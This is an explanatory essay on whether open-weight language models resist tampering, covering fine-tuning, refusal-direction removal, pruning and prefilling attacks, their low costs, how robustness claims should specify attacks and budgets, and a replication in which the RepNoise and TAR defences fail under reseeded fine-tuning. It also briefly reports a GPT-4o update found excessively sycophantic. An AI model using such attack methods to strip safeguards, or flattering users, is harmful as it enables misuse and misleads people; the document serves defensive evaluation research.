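# Does resisting one kind of attack show that a model is tamper-resistant? Evidence, threat models and the wording of robustness claims

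## What does it mean to say that a model resists tampering?

In work on large language models (the programs behind chatbots), tamper resistance is the ability of a model's built-in protections against harmful use to survive when somebody alters the model itself. This can mean training the model further on new examples or editing its weights, also called parameters. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that make up the model. Training sets their values, and together they determine the model's output for a given input. Typing a cunning request into a chat window leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not alter the model.

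The question matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Most models loosely called "open source" are open only in this sense, because their developers withhold the training data and pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

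A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can screen requests and replies with classifiers, watch accounts for abuse, ban users and switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a downloaded copy. A filter released with the weights is a separate program that users can choose not to run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. They also compare two OpenAI releases to show that a company can't recall open weights. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found an update excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. It can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI can stop distributing the model,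 but existing copies will still work, and nobody can see what their owners do with them.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts protections into four kinds: limits on the model's capabilities, training that makes it behave well, outside controls such as filters, and rules about who gets access. Open release removes the last two. Any remaining protection must be in the weights, and discussions of tamper resistance use "safeguard" to mean this kind of protection.

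A safeguard in the weights can make a model refuse harmful requests, or it can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker has to change only how the model responds. To keep knowledge out, developers either filter dangerous text from the training data or apply an "unlearning" method afterwards, which tries to suppress what the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text on the kinds of biology that are useful for both weapons and medicine. The models did poorly on questions about such biology and showed no loss elsewhere. If a model really lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to supply it, but this can be as easy as putting the relevant text into the prompt, and the filtered models did use dangerous information supplied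 that way.

The two kinds also need different tests. For refusal, evaluators measure how often and how fully a model complies with harmful requests. For knowledge, they test the model with questions, most often from WMDP, a multiple-choice set on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without containing it.

### Tampering and the families of attack

Tampering here means changing a model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate values the network computes between prompt and reply. *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark for tamper resistance by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), uses the word this way. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) uses it only for changes to the weights, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines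 it as secret interference with a system during its development, such as planting hidden code.

An attack family is a set of attacks that work by the same means. Input attacks belong in the list even though they are not tampering, because anyone who holds the weights can also use them, alone or combined with tampering.

| Family | Examples | What it changes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Full or low-rank, on harmful or on benign data | The weights, through further training | Often minutes and tens of dollars; much more for the largest models |
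| Direct weight editing | Pruning; removing a refusal direction | The weights, without further training | Usually less than fine-tuning |
| Activation or embedding changes | Steering or perturbing internal values | The computation while the model runs; the stored weights stay as they were | Modest, but the change has to be in place at every use |
| Input attacks | Jailbreak prompts; prefilling a reply | Only the text that the model works from | Next to nothing for prefilling; automated prompt searches cost more |

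Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, which takes far less memory. Pruning deletes part of the network. Removing a refusal direction, also called "abliteration", relies on the finding that, to a first approximation, a single direction in a model's activations carries the difference between refusing and complying. The attacker estimates this direction and edits the weights so that the model can no longer write to it. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence against this attack, notes that a small set of prompts suffices and that open-source tools automate the edit. Prefilling leaves the model unchanged; the attacker writes the opening words of its answer in an agreeable tone, and the model continues from there.

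Tampering with a model can cost very little. Qi (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, reported that ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents were enough to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so closed weights don't fully protect a model if the provider lets customers fine-tune it. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under 200 dollars of computing, a result that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that their tampering attacks were more efficient than the leading prompt searches, measured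 by the number of passes through the network. However, Tse and colleagues note that just running the largest open-weight models, let alone fine-tuning them, takes substantial hardware and expertise, so the risk from those models lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

An attack configuration is one attack within a family, with its data, settings and random seed all specified. The seed is the number that fixes random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Two fine-tuning runs that differ only in the seed are two configurations. The attack budget is everything we assume the attacker can use, including training steps, computing power, data, attempts and skill.

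### The claim written out

Call the released model M, and write a(M) for the model under attack a. Let H measure harmfulness, meaning how far the model complies with harmful requests or shows knowledge that it should lack, and let C measure general capability. To say that M resists tampering is then to say:

> For every attack a in the set A that stays within the budget B, either H(a(M)) < t or C(M) − C(a(M)) > c.

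A model resists tampering if its harmfulness stays below a threshold t after any attack within the attacker's budget, unless the attack reduces the model's capability by more than c. The exception is there because a model that gives confident but wrong answers to every dangerous question is of little use to anyone. Hossain and colleagues apply the same condition in their tests, counting an attack only if the model loses at most 10% of its score on a general-knowledge exam.

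However, M can satisfy the formula even if it was already useless. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a safeguard that simply overwrote the weights with noise would be strongly tamper-resistant and worthless, so the claim always presupposes that the released model is a good one. H can also mislead. Brugere and colleagues warn that the usual harm classifiers score gibberish and evasive replies as safe, so a model that has merely stopped making sense looks well defended.

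The sentence "this model resists tampering" has no content until someone specifies A, B, t and c. It is true of almost every model if A contains only one weak configuration, and false of every model if A contains all possible changes to the weights and B has no limit. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of what it cost to train the model, since they could train their own model without safeguards.

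Between the extremes, changing only A or only t can change whether a model counts as resistant. Che and colleagues took a Llama 3 model that answered 70% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly and applied an unlearning method called ELM, which lowered its score to 24%, about what guessing would yield. The best of their five input attacks raised the score to 38%, and the best of their six tampering attacks raised it to 71%, so the knowledge was all still there. If t is 40%, the model resists every attack in A when A consists of the input attacks, but fails badly when A includes the tampering attacks. If t is 30%, it fails either way.

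Published defences differ just as much in what they include in A. RepNoise, a defence from 2024, assumes an attacker who only fine-tunes. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that RepNoise's threat model leaves out pruning and other direct edits. Brugere and colleagues test INSEP against four ways of editing the weights and against prefilling, but exclude harmful fine-tuning as a separate threat with its own defences. Both defences are for open-weight models and could truthfully be labelled "resists tampering", but their sets of attacks do not overlap.

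Researchers can fill in the letters. O'Brien and colleagues say that their filtered models show substantial resistance to fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text. This claim specifies the attack family, the kind of data and the budget. Qi and colleagues point out that safe makers have long done the same. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe holds out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools, and people don't read it as a claim about explosives.

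Even a complete claim covers more attacks than any test can. The learning rate of a fine-tuning run can take any value in a continuous range, and the attacker can also vary the data, the number of steps, the training algorithm and the seed, so A is infinite. A test covers only a finite subset of it. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks, which is a lot by the standards of the field, and Casper and colleagues judge exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. A single configuration that pushes H past t with capability intact refutes the claim, but if every tested attack fails, resistance to the rest of A can still only be inferred.

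### Accidents and adversaries

People can remove a model's safeguards by accident. For example, a firm might fine-tune a model on its customer correspondence and weaken the model's refusals as a side effect. Qi found in 2023 that ordinary data erode safeguards, though less than harmful data do. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports experiments in which 100 harmless examples were enough. Two specially aligned versions of a Llama 3 model complied with none of the harmful test requests beforehand; after full fine-tuning on those examples, the attack success rate was 85.7% for one and 59.6% for the other. Harmful data may well still do more damage, but these results show that the side effect of harmless data can be large.

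Qi and colleagues call the accidental case an average-case safety problem and the deliberate one a worst-case security problem. The phrase "for every attack in A" sets a worst-case standard. For accidents, the standard would be that H stays below t in, say, 99 of 100 fine-tuning runs of the kind that ordinary users carry out. A safeguard could meet that standard and still fail against the first person who deliberately searches for a run that breaks it. Conversely, withstanding harmful fine-tuning supports a claim that a model withstands benign fine-tuning only if A included benign fine-tuning.

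How often a model loses its safeguards matters for accidents but hardly at all for attacks. Tse and colleagues note that once one person has made a version without safeguards, it can circulate like any other file, and the people who then use it need no skill. An accident can also enable deliberate misuse. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes a model, damages its safeguards without noticing and publishes the result, which someone with worse intentions then finds.

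### The defender moves first

The developer of an open-weight model commits to M before release, and the attacker then chooses a with access to M. Brugere and colleagues assume that the defender acts once and never sees the prompts the attacker will use, while the attacker has unlimited offline computing time and picks the settings. They score each defence against the strongest attack that still leaves the model coherent. Tamirisa and colleagues use the same order of moves but give the attacker much less compute, roughly 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. In both versions, the defender tries to minimise the highest value of H over A, and the attacker searches for the attack that reaches it.

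When a new jailbreak appears for a closed model, the company notices and patches it, and the attacker has to start again. After an open release, the developer can publish a repaired version, but it helps only where people choose to install it, and an attacker will keep the old one. The attacker can also read the paper that describes the defence, practise on a private copy as often as the budget allows, and fail many times without being detected. The attacker has no deadline either, so a developer who claims in 2026 that a model resists all fine-tuning within some budget is also making a claim about fine-tuning methods published in 2027.

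## How much evidence does one passed test provide?

One successful attack refutes the claim that a model resists every attack in A, however many other attacks failed, while each failed attack rules out only one possible counterexample.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, based his account of science on an asymmetry between refuting a universal law and establishing one. Experiments can refute a law but can't establish it, because it covers more cases than anybody can check. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, found the same asymmetry in computer security. We can learn that a system is insecure by watching somebody break it, but no observation could show that it is secure, because it may have a hole that nobody has found yet.

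Herley's argument also counts against dismissing every safeguard in advance. An undated prediction that somebody will break a safeguard can never be proved wrong, because the break could still come later. Herley used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that somebody will guess it. "Every safeguard will eventually be broken" is therefore no more testable than "this model is secure". The claim that a model resists the attacks in A within budget B is testable, because one successful attack from A within B would refute it.

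A refutation needs checking too, because the harm classifier may have scored a harmless reply as harmful, or the attacker may have exceeded the budget. Popper treats a falsification as final only if other people can repeat it. Once they have, later passes cannot restore the claim, and the developer has to repair the defence or narrow the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends this as the normal way to develop security claims, through one counterexample after another. Popper thought scientific theories develop this way, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought the same of mathematical theorems.

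### What makes a pass count

Popper calls a theory "corroborated" when it has stood up to severe tests. Merely not having failed yet is not enough, because anybody can invent any number of theories that agree with all the observations so far. He also thinks the number of successes is a poor guide. He judges "all crows are black" to be less well corroborated than Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, even though the claim about crows has more observations behind it. Popper gives palmists no credit when their predictions come true, because the wording is so cautious that the predictions could hardly fail. Calling a model "robust" without naming any attacks or budget has much the same problem, since almost any test result is compatible with the word.

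Popper never worked out how to assess severity in a statistical setting. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) does so in *Severe Testing* with two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have been very likely to do worse in the test if it were false. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the second condition, which concerns how likely the test procedure was to expose a flaw if there was one.

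Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the procedure was practically guaranteed to produce agreement with the claim. Her example is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. A developer can do something similar by trying several attacks and then writing the threat model around the ones that failed. Tuning a defence on one attack is less objectionable, since the finished model may really withstand that attack. But a developer who keeps adjusting the defence until the attack fails is bound to end up with a pass, and that pass doesn't test the model against any other attack.

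By the same reasoning, a pass is strong evidence that an error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it. In statistics, a test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if there is one. Mayo objects to the common advice to draw no conclusion from a null result, because a null result from a high-powered test is evidence that there is no effect of a size that matters. She doesn't accept sincere effort as a substitute for power, though some readers of Popper do. A team can try very hard to break its own model with an attack that would have failed against almost any model.

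Severity also depends on the claim one draws from the result. In Mayo's numerical example, 100 measurements of the temperature of a body of water average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. With the same data, the claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98, the claim that it is above 151 with 0.84, and the claim that it is above 153 with 0.16. Similarly, a fine-tuning attack that reliably strips the refusals from undefended models is a severe test of whether a model resists that kind of fine-tuning, but a weak test of whether it resists tampering in general, because a model that resists the fine-tuning but loses its refusals when pruned would also pass.

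### The same question in probabilities

Popper and Mayo assess how well a claim has been tested and decline to say how probable it is. Bayesians do put a probability on the claim, and they revise it as results come in. Since H already stands for harmfulness, let R be the hypothesis that the model resists every attack family in the claim, and let F be the family that the evaluators tested. Bayes' rule in its odds form is then:

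> P(R | pass F) / P(not R | pass F) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(pass F | R) / P(pass F | not R)]

The odds on R after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. This ratio is the probability of a pass if R is true divided by the probability of a pass if R is false.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that R has a probability of 0.10 before the test (odds of 1 to 9), and that a model for which R is true passes with probability 0.95. The other 0.05 allows for errors such as a misfiring classifier, since such a model should pass any fair test. If the developer tuned the defence on F, a model vulnerable to another family of attacks still has a good chance of passing, say 0.60. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and passing raises the probability of R from 0.10 to about 0.15. If instead the test was hard to pass without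 all-round resistance, so that a model for which R is false passes with probability 0.10, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability of R rises to about 0.51.

The result "the model withstood fine-tuning" can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence of tamper resistance, depending entirely on P(pass F | not R), the probability that a model without tamper resistance would pass the fine-tuning test. To estimate this probability, readers would need to know how the developers built the defence and what else would have passed the test, but reports seldom include this information.

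A failure changes R more than a pass does. For the tuned defence, a pass raises R from 0.10 to 0.15, while a failure lowers it to about 0.014. If others reproduce the failure, the probability falls to practically zero.

Readers with different priors will end with different probabilities. A reader who gave R a probability of 0.02 reaches about 0.03 after the weak test and 0.16 after the strong one, while a reader who started at 0.50 reaches 0.61 and 0.90. They can still agree on the ratios of 1.6 and 9.5, and a test report can give evidence for the ratio even if it can't settle the prior.

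### What "not R" contains

The figure of 0.60 comes from combining two ways for R to be false. The model may be weak against nearly everything, including F, or it may resist F and fall to something else. Suppose the second possibility has a prior probability of 0.55, because the developer worked on F in particular, and general weakness has the remaining 0.35. Suppose also that a model that resists F passes with probability 0.95 and a generally weak one with probability 0.05. If R is false, the overall chance of a pass is then exactly 0.60.

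After the pass, the probability of general weakness drops from 0.35 to about 0.03. Most of that difference goes to "resists F but falls to something else", which rises from 0.55 to 0.82, while R rises only from 0.10 to 0.15. We can now be about 97% sure that the model resists F. But the pass was equally likely under R and "resists F but falls to something else", so their ratio is still 0.10 to 0.55, and any number of further attacks from F would leave it unchanged. Even if we became certain that the model resists F, the probability of R could not exceed 0.10/0.65, which is about 0.15.

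Leaving out the possibility that the defence works only against F makes the evidence for R look much stronger. If we compare R only with general weakness, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the probability of R rises to 0.68. Mayo calls this mistake non-exhaustive contrastivism and illustrates it with an example from three defenders of Bayes factors, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite factor. Yet it hardly tests the 90% figure, because it doesn't rule out 30% or 60%. In work on safeguards, the corresponding mistake is to attack a defended model and an undefended one, find that only the undefended one gives way, and conclude that the defended model resists tampering. The comparison shows that the defence has some effect, but not whether it works only against F.

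### A second test

In the case of the tuned defence, the probability of R is 0.15. The model is now also tested against a second attack family, G. If R is true, a model that passed F passes G with probability 0.95. How much a second pass changes the probability of R depends on what share of the models that passed F without being robust all round would also pass G.

If G is nearly a duplicate of F, almost all of them would pass it. If the probability of passing is 0.95 for both groups of models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and R stays at 0.15. If G works differently from F, perhaps only 30% of those models would pass it, and R rises to about 0.36.

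| What the model has passed | P(pass) if R is true | P(pass) if R is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of R afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 0.10 |
| F, with a defence tuned on F | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| F, as a demanding test | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.51 |
| F with a tuned defence, then G, a near-duplicate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| F with a tuned defence, then G, largely independent | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.36 |

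An evaluation with twenty attacks may thus provide only slightly more evidence for R than an evaluation with one. If the twenty are variants of the same fine-tuning attack, they tend to succeed or fail together, so after the first pass the other results are mostly predictable. Re-runs with different random seeds are even closer to duplicates, though they do guard against a fluke. Multiplying twenty likelihood ratios as if the tests were independent is a serious error, because each probability has to be conditional on the earlier passes. With ratios of 1.6, treating ten passes as independent would raise the probability of R from 0.10 to above 0.90, when the correct figure might be no higher than 0.15.

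Popper reached the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He gives the first corroborating instances far more weight than later ones. Later instances can still raise a theory's standing considerably if they are very different from the earlier ones.

Mayo uses an everyday example to show how different tests can add up. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a trip to Britain, and all three show a gain of four or five pounds. Any one scale could be off. But all three also register three extra pounds when she picks up three copies of her one-pound book, and they show no change in the books' weight after the trip. It would be a bizarre coincidence if scales that agree on known weights were all wrong in the same direction about hers. The combined inference is stronger than any single reading, and Mayo calls this "lift-off". It depends on the scales not sharing a fault, because three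 scales with the same defective spring would agree perfectly and provide about as much evidence as one.

Researchers can measure how far two attack families share faults by attacking many models with both. Without such measurements, a reader has to judge whether the attacks are independent by looking at how they work.

### Where the three accounts part

Popper, Mayo and the Bayesians agree that a pass provides almost no evidence for a claim if it would have happened even if the claim were false. Popper in effect calls such a test lenient, though he doesn't use that word. For Mayo, the test doesn't meet her second condition, and in Bayes' rule the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They disagree about what to do next.

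Popper denied that corroboration could be a probability. The claim that a model resists both fine-tuning and pruning can never be more probable than the claim that it resists fine-tuning, because the broader claim includes the narrower one. But the broader claim can be refuted in more ways, so surviving tests can corroborate it more. Popper concluded that if we want claims that have survived risky tests, we aren't looking for the most probable ones. A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that an improbable claim may become probable as evidence comes in.

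Mayo would keep both notions, how probable a claim is and how well it has been tested, for different purposes. Her example is the Higgs boson, which physicists thought probable, or even necessary, well before they came to regard it as well tested in about 2012. A model trained without any text on dangerous biology is a similar case. R may deserve a fairly high prior, because there are good reasons to expect that an attacker will have trouble extracting knowledge that was never in the training data, but R is untested until somebody attacks the model.

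They disagree most over whether it matters how the data were selected. A Bayes factor test considers only the probability of the data under the two hypotheses, not the experimenter's plan for gathering them. Mayo thinks this is disastrous, and her book describes a case at Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up for trials of chemotherapy matched to their tumours. The researchers behind the prediction model had validated it after removing over half of the original samples and keeping those that fitted best. When another team kept the training and test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

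Suppose a developer tries ten unrelated attacks, each of which a non-robust model would survive with probability 0.30, and publishes one pass. A reader who puts 0.30 into Bayes' rule will be badly misled, because the reader has learned only that the developer had at least one pass to show. The probability of that is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, and a careful Bayesian would use this figure instead. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the pass is almost no evidence of robustness, and Mayo would agree. The disagreement between Bayesians and Mayo therefore matters less for tamper resistance than for statistics in general, provided that the reader knows about the other nine attacks. If the reader doesn't, neither method helps. The omission is especially bad when the claim is universal, because any success among the unpublished attacks would refute it.

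Mayo's account is more useful to someone designing a test, because it focuses on the flaws that the test could have caught. But someone deciding whether to release a model needs probabilities, even rough ones.

### Why a random sample of attacks is no answer

Pollsters and factory inspectors also draw conclusions about many cases from a few, and they can estimate their likely error. If an inspector draws 100 items at random and finds no defects, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the batch are defective, because if 3% were defective, a sample with no defects would turn up less than 5% of the time. The same calculation would apply to 100 failed attacks only if they had been drawn at random from all the attacks the claim covers.

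An attacker can try more attacks than an evaluator and doesn't have to choose them at random. Suppose one attack configuration in 1,000 breaks the model. An evaluator who tries 100 at random has a 90% chance of finding no break. An attacker who tries 3,000 at random has a 95% chance of finding one, and a real attacker will do better by reading about the defence and starting with attacks it wasn't built to stop. The inspector's 3% is a limit on how common successful attacks are, but the attacker needs only one. For example, someone with the weights of the unlearned Llama 3 model that Che and colleagues tested would have skipped the input attacks and used the tampering attack that restored the knowledge.

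Herley quotes a textbook that states this as a rule for defenders, who should expect an intruder to use any available means. He notes that few people would take the rule literally, because many things that could happen never do. The usual argument for the rule is that many computer exploits cost almost nothing. With open-weight models, copies with the safeguards removed also circulate freely, so only one attacker needs to look for the weakest point.

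Evaluators also can't sample randomly from all possible attacks. Random sampling requires giving each member of the population a known chance of selection, which is impossible here because the population includes families of attacks that nobody has invented. An evaluator can draw random learning rates from a range, or random subsets of a dataset, but she learns something only about the part of one family that those samples cover. Popper considers rating a hypothesis by the ratio of tests passed to tests not yet tried, and rejects the idea because the ratio is always zero.

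Random sampling works for accidental damage, because customers who fine-tune a model on their own business data aren't searching for its weakest point. A developer can collect typical fine-tuning jobs and run a random sample of them. If about 300 runs caused no loss of safeguards, that would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of such jobs cause such a loss. The figure applies only to customers like those in the sample.

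### Two answers that go too far

Passing one test is evidence of tamper resistance, if only a little. If a pass were equally probable whether or not R is true, a failure would be too, since the two probabilities add up to 1. Anybody who would count a failure against the model therefore has to count a pass in its favour. Some sceptics hold that a pass is no evidence at all, because the set of possible attacks is infinite, the evaluators tried only a handful, and one success by anybody would refute the claim. Those reasons are true, but they don't make a pass equally probable either way. Even a pass that barely raises the probability of R can make it nearly certain that the model resists the tested kind of attack, which is worth knowing for some purposes. For example, a developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model through an interface, with no access to the weights, has less reason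 to worry about pruning.

The sceptic is right when the developer tuned the defence until the attack failed, or picked the attack from many because it failed. The ratio for R can then be so close to 1 that the reader loses nothing by ignoring the pass.

The opposite answer, that one pass shows general robustness, usually rests on the assumption that resistance is a single quantity, so a model that withstands a strong attack of one kind must be hard to attack in other ways. A pass on F can't confirm that assumption; only results from other attack families can. If it were true, "resists F but falls to something else" would have a low prior, and the inference would be reasonable. With that prior at 0.05 instead of 0.55, and general weakness at 0.85, a pass on the demanding test above raises the probability of R to 0.51. Even under this favourable assumption, R is only about as likely as not,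 which is much weaker than what a reader would take the word "robust" to mean.

### Enough evidence for what?

A result can make a claim more probable and still leave the claim too improbable to act on. After her temperature example, Mayo remarks that what to do about the result is a separate matter. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 still leaves an 85% chance that some attack family covered by the claim would break the model.

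The probability required depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing the weights brings a benefit if R is true and a loss if R is false, both compared with not releasing them. On average, release does more good than harm only if the probability of R exceeds loss/(loss + benefit). If the loss and benefit are equal, the threshold is 0.50, and passing the demanding test raises the probability just above that. If the loss is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.90, and every case in the table falls well short. Because a developer can't recall open weights, the loss is larger than it would be for a model the developer could patch or switch off. But it may be small if the model provides no dangerous information that an attacker couldn't find in a library, and then the developer may not need R to be true.

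Lower-stakes decisions need less evidence. A laboratory choosing which of two defences to develop further can use a likelihood ratio of 1.6 if it has no better evidence, and a probability of 0.15 may well justify paying for a test with a second attack family. If a release requires a probability of 0.90, a model starting at 0.15 would have to pass tests with four more families, each as independent of all the earlier ones as G was of F in the favourable case, and evaluators may have trouble finding four such families.

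## Does the result hold even within the family that was tested?

The calculations in the last section assumed that a test on attack family F covers the whole family. Under that assumption, one pass made it about 97% certain that the model resists F. Real tests cover only a few configurations, and a model may resist those but fail against a slightly different one. Qi and colleagues checked whether this had happened with two published defences, RepNoise and TAR. They chose these two because both came with a clear threat model and a definition of failure, and they kept their own attacks within those threat models. For example, they did not use pruning, because both defences were claimed to resist only fine-tuning.

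### How RepNoise and TAR work

Domenic Rosati and colleagues published RepNoise in 2024. The name is short for representation noising, and the representations are the activations that encode a piece of text inside the model. As Qi and colleagues describe the method, it trains the model to minimise a loss with three parts:

> L = L_retain − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

L_retain is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, so keeping it low keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training pushes this error up. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful material differ from random noise in each layer, and α and β set the weight of each part. If the method works, someone who later fine-tunes the model on harmful answers finds no usable structure to build on. In the original tests, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters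 still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Rosati and colleagues did note that the defence could fail outside the range of learning rates they tested. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.)

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard resembles RepNoise and trains the model to push its representations of restricted text towards fixed random vectors. The safeguard alone holds up badly against fine-tuning attacks, which raise accuracy on restricted biology questions from 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to an average of 62%.

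TAR then trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, the developer's program fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures at points along the way how well the attacked model still withholds the knowledge. It then adjusts the weights from which the attack started, so that the next simulated attack will do worse. With θ for the weights before an attack and a(θ) for the weights after it, the program looks for the θ that minimises

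> λ₁ · (average over simulated attacks a of L_TR(a(θ))) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is lowest when the attacked model gives equal probability to every possible next token, which makes its predictions as uninformative as possible. L_retain again preserves performance on ordinary text. Calculating exactly how θ affects a(θ) would require differentiating through a whole fine-tuning run, which takes too much computation with billions of weights. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction calculated after the attack directly to the pre-attack weights.

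With this second stage, average accuracy on restricted biology after an attack falls from 62% to 35%, compared with about 70% for the undefended model. The model's score on the rest of a general-knowledge exam also drops, from 67% to 55%.

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 attacks, most of which failed. Two attacks that used low-rank fine-tuning succeeded. TAR therefore had a known weakness from the start within the family of attacks it was tested on, although the headline average did not show it.

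### The same attack with another seed

To test RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the released model and the original code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which they randomised. The original code always used the same order and always picked the model's most likely next token, so rerunning it would have produced the same result every time. They ran each attack with five seeds. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as the same model attacked without the defence.

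TAR had the same problem. Before any attack, the defended model answered about 25% of the restricted biology questions correctly. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of the three attacks did not raise accuracy and that the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run exceeded 60% for all three. The Llama 3 model that TAR started from scores 71%. The published figures again lay within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate, but each was a single result, and results varied widely between runs.

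Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the finding and traced it to a fault in a data-loading library. The library had replaced their seeds with a default one, so their test attacks presented the data only in orders that TAR had already trained against. After the correction, the results at 1,000 steps varied with the seed, but the defence held for the first 500 steps in all five runs they plotted. Their revised tests stop at 500 steps and use three seeds per attack. The claim is now narrower and better supported, and 500 steps is still far longer than the 64-step attacks used in training.

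### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Evaluators can't sample at random from all possible attacks, but they can sample seeds. An attacker normally has no way of knowing in advance which seeds will work. Ordinary statistics therefore apply to repeated runs of one configuration. Let p be the probability that a single run succeeds. The probability of at least one success in n independent runs is then

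> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator runs an attack five times and it fails every time. The 95% upper bound on its success rate, p, is still about 0.45, because an attack that works 45% of the time would fail five times in a row about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.45)⁵ ≈ 0.05).

| Runs | Upper bound on p if all runs fail (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.20 | Chance of at least one success if p = 0.05 |
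|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 26% | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 59 | 5% | above 0.99 | 0.95 |

An attack that works one time in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An evaluator who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing no success, and one who runs it five times still has a 33% chance.

The attacker can keep the best run and delete the rest. They can easily check for refusals by asking the model something harmful, and can test its knowledge with public question sets such as WMDP. If each run succeeds with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average to get one success. A defence that defeats four runs out of five therefore multiplies the attacker's cost by five. If a run costs 30 dollars, the total is only about 150 dollars. For the largest models, where a single run needs expensive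 hardware, a fivefold increase could put some attackers off.

The developer needs far more runs than the attacker. To keep the chance of a break below 5% against an attacker who makes ten attempts, the chance of success on each attempt, p, has to be below about 0.5%. To show this with 95% confidence from passes and failures alone, the developer would need about 585 runs without a single successful attack, and that would cover only one configuration.

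However, counting passes and failures ignores how far each run ended from the threshold for harmfulness. Five runs that all end far below it are more reassuring than five that end just under it, but the bound is 45% in both cases. TAR's results over the first 500 steps are reassuring in this way, because the attacker's prediction error stayed on a high plateau in all five runs. The results at 1,000 steps were scattered, so the pessimistic bound is a fair guide there.

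### Other small changes

Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with a widely used public training program instead of the code written for each defence. The attacks on RepNoise then succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended reference. The attacks on TAR also became generally more reliable. RepNoise may have looked stronger in the original tests partly because the attack was inefficient. Its code trained the model to reproduce the question and even the blank padding along with the harmful answer.

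The original RepNoise tests had another flaw. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and run the attack. It's hard to tell whether this favoured the defence or the attack, because both used the overlapping questions.

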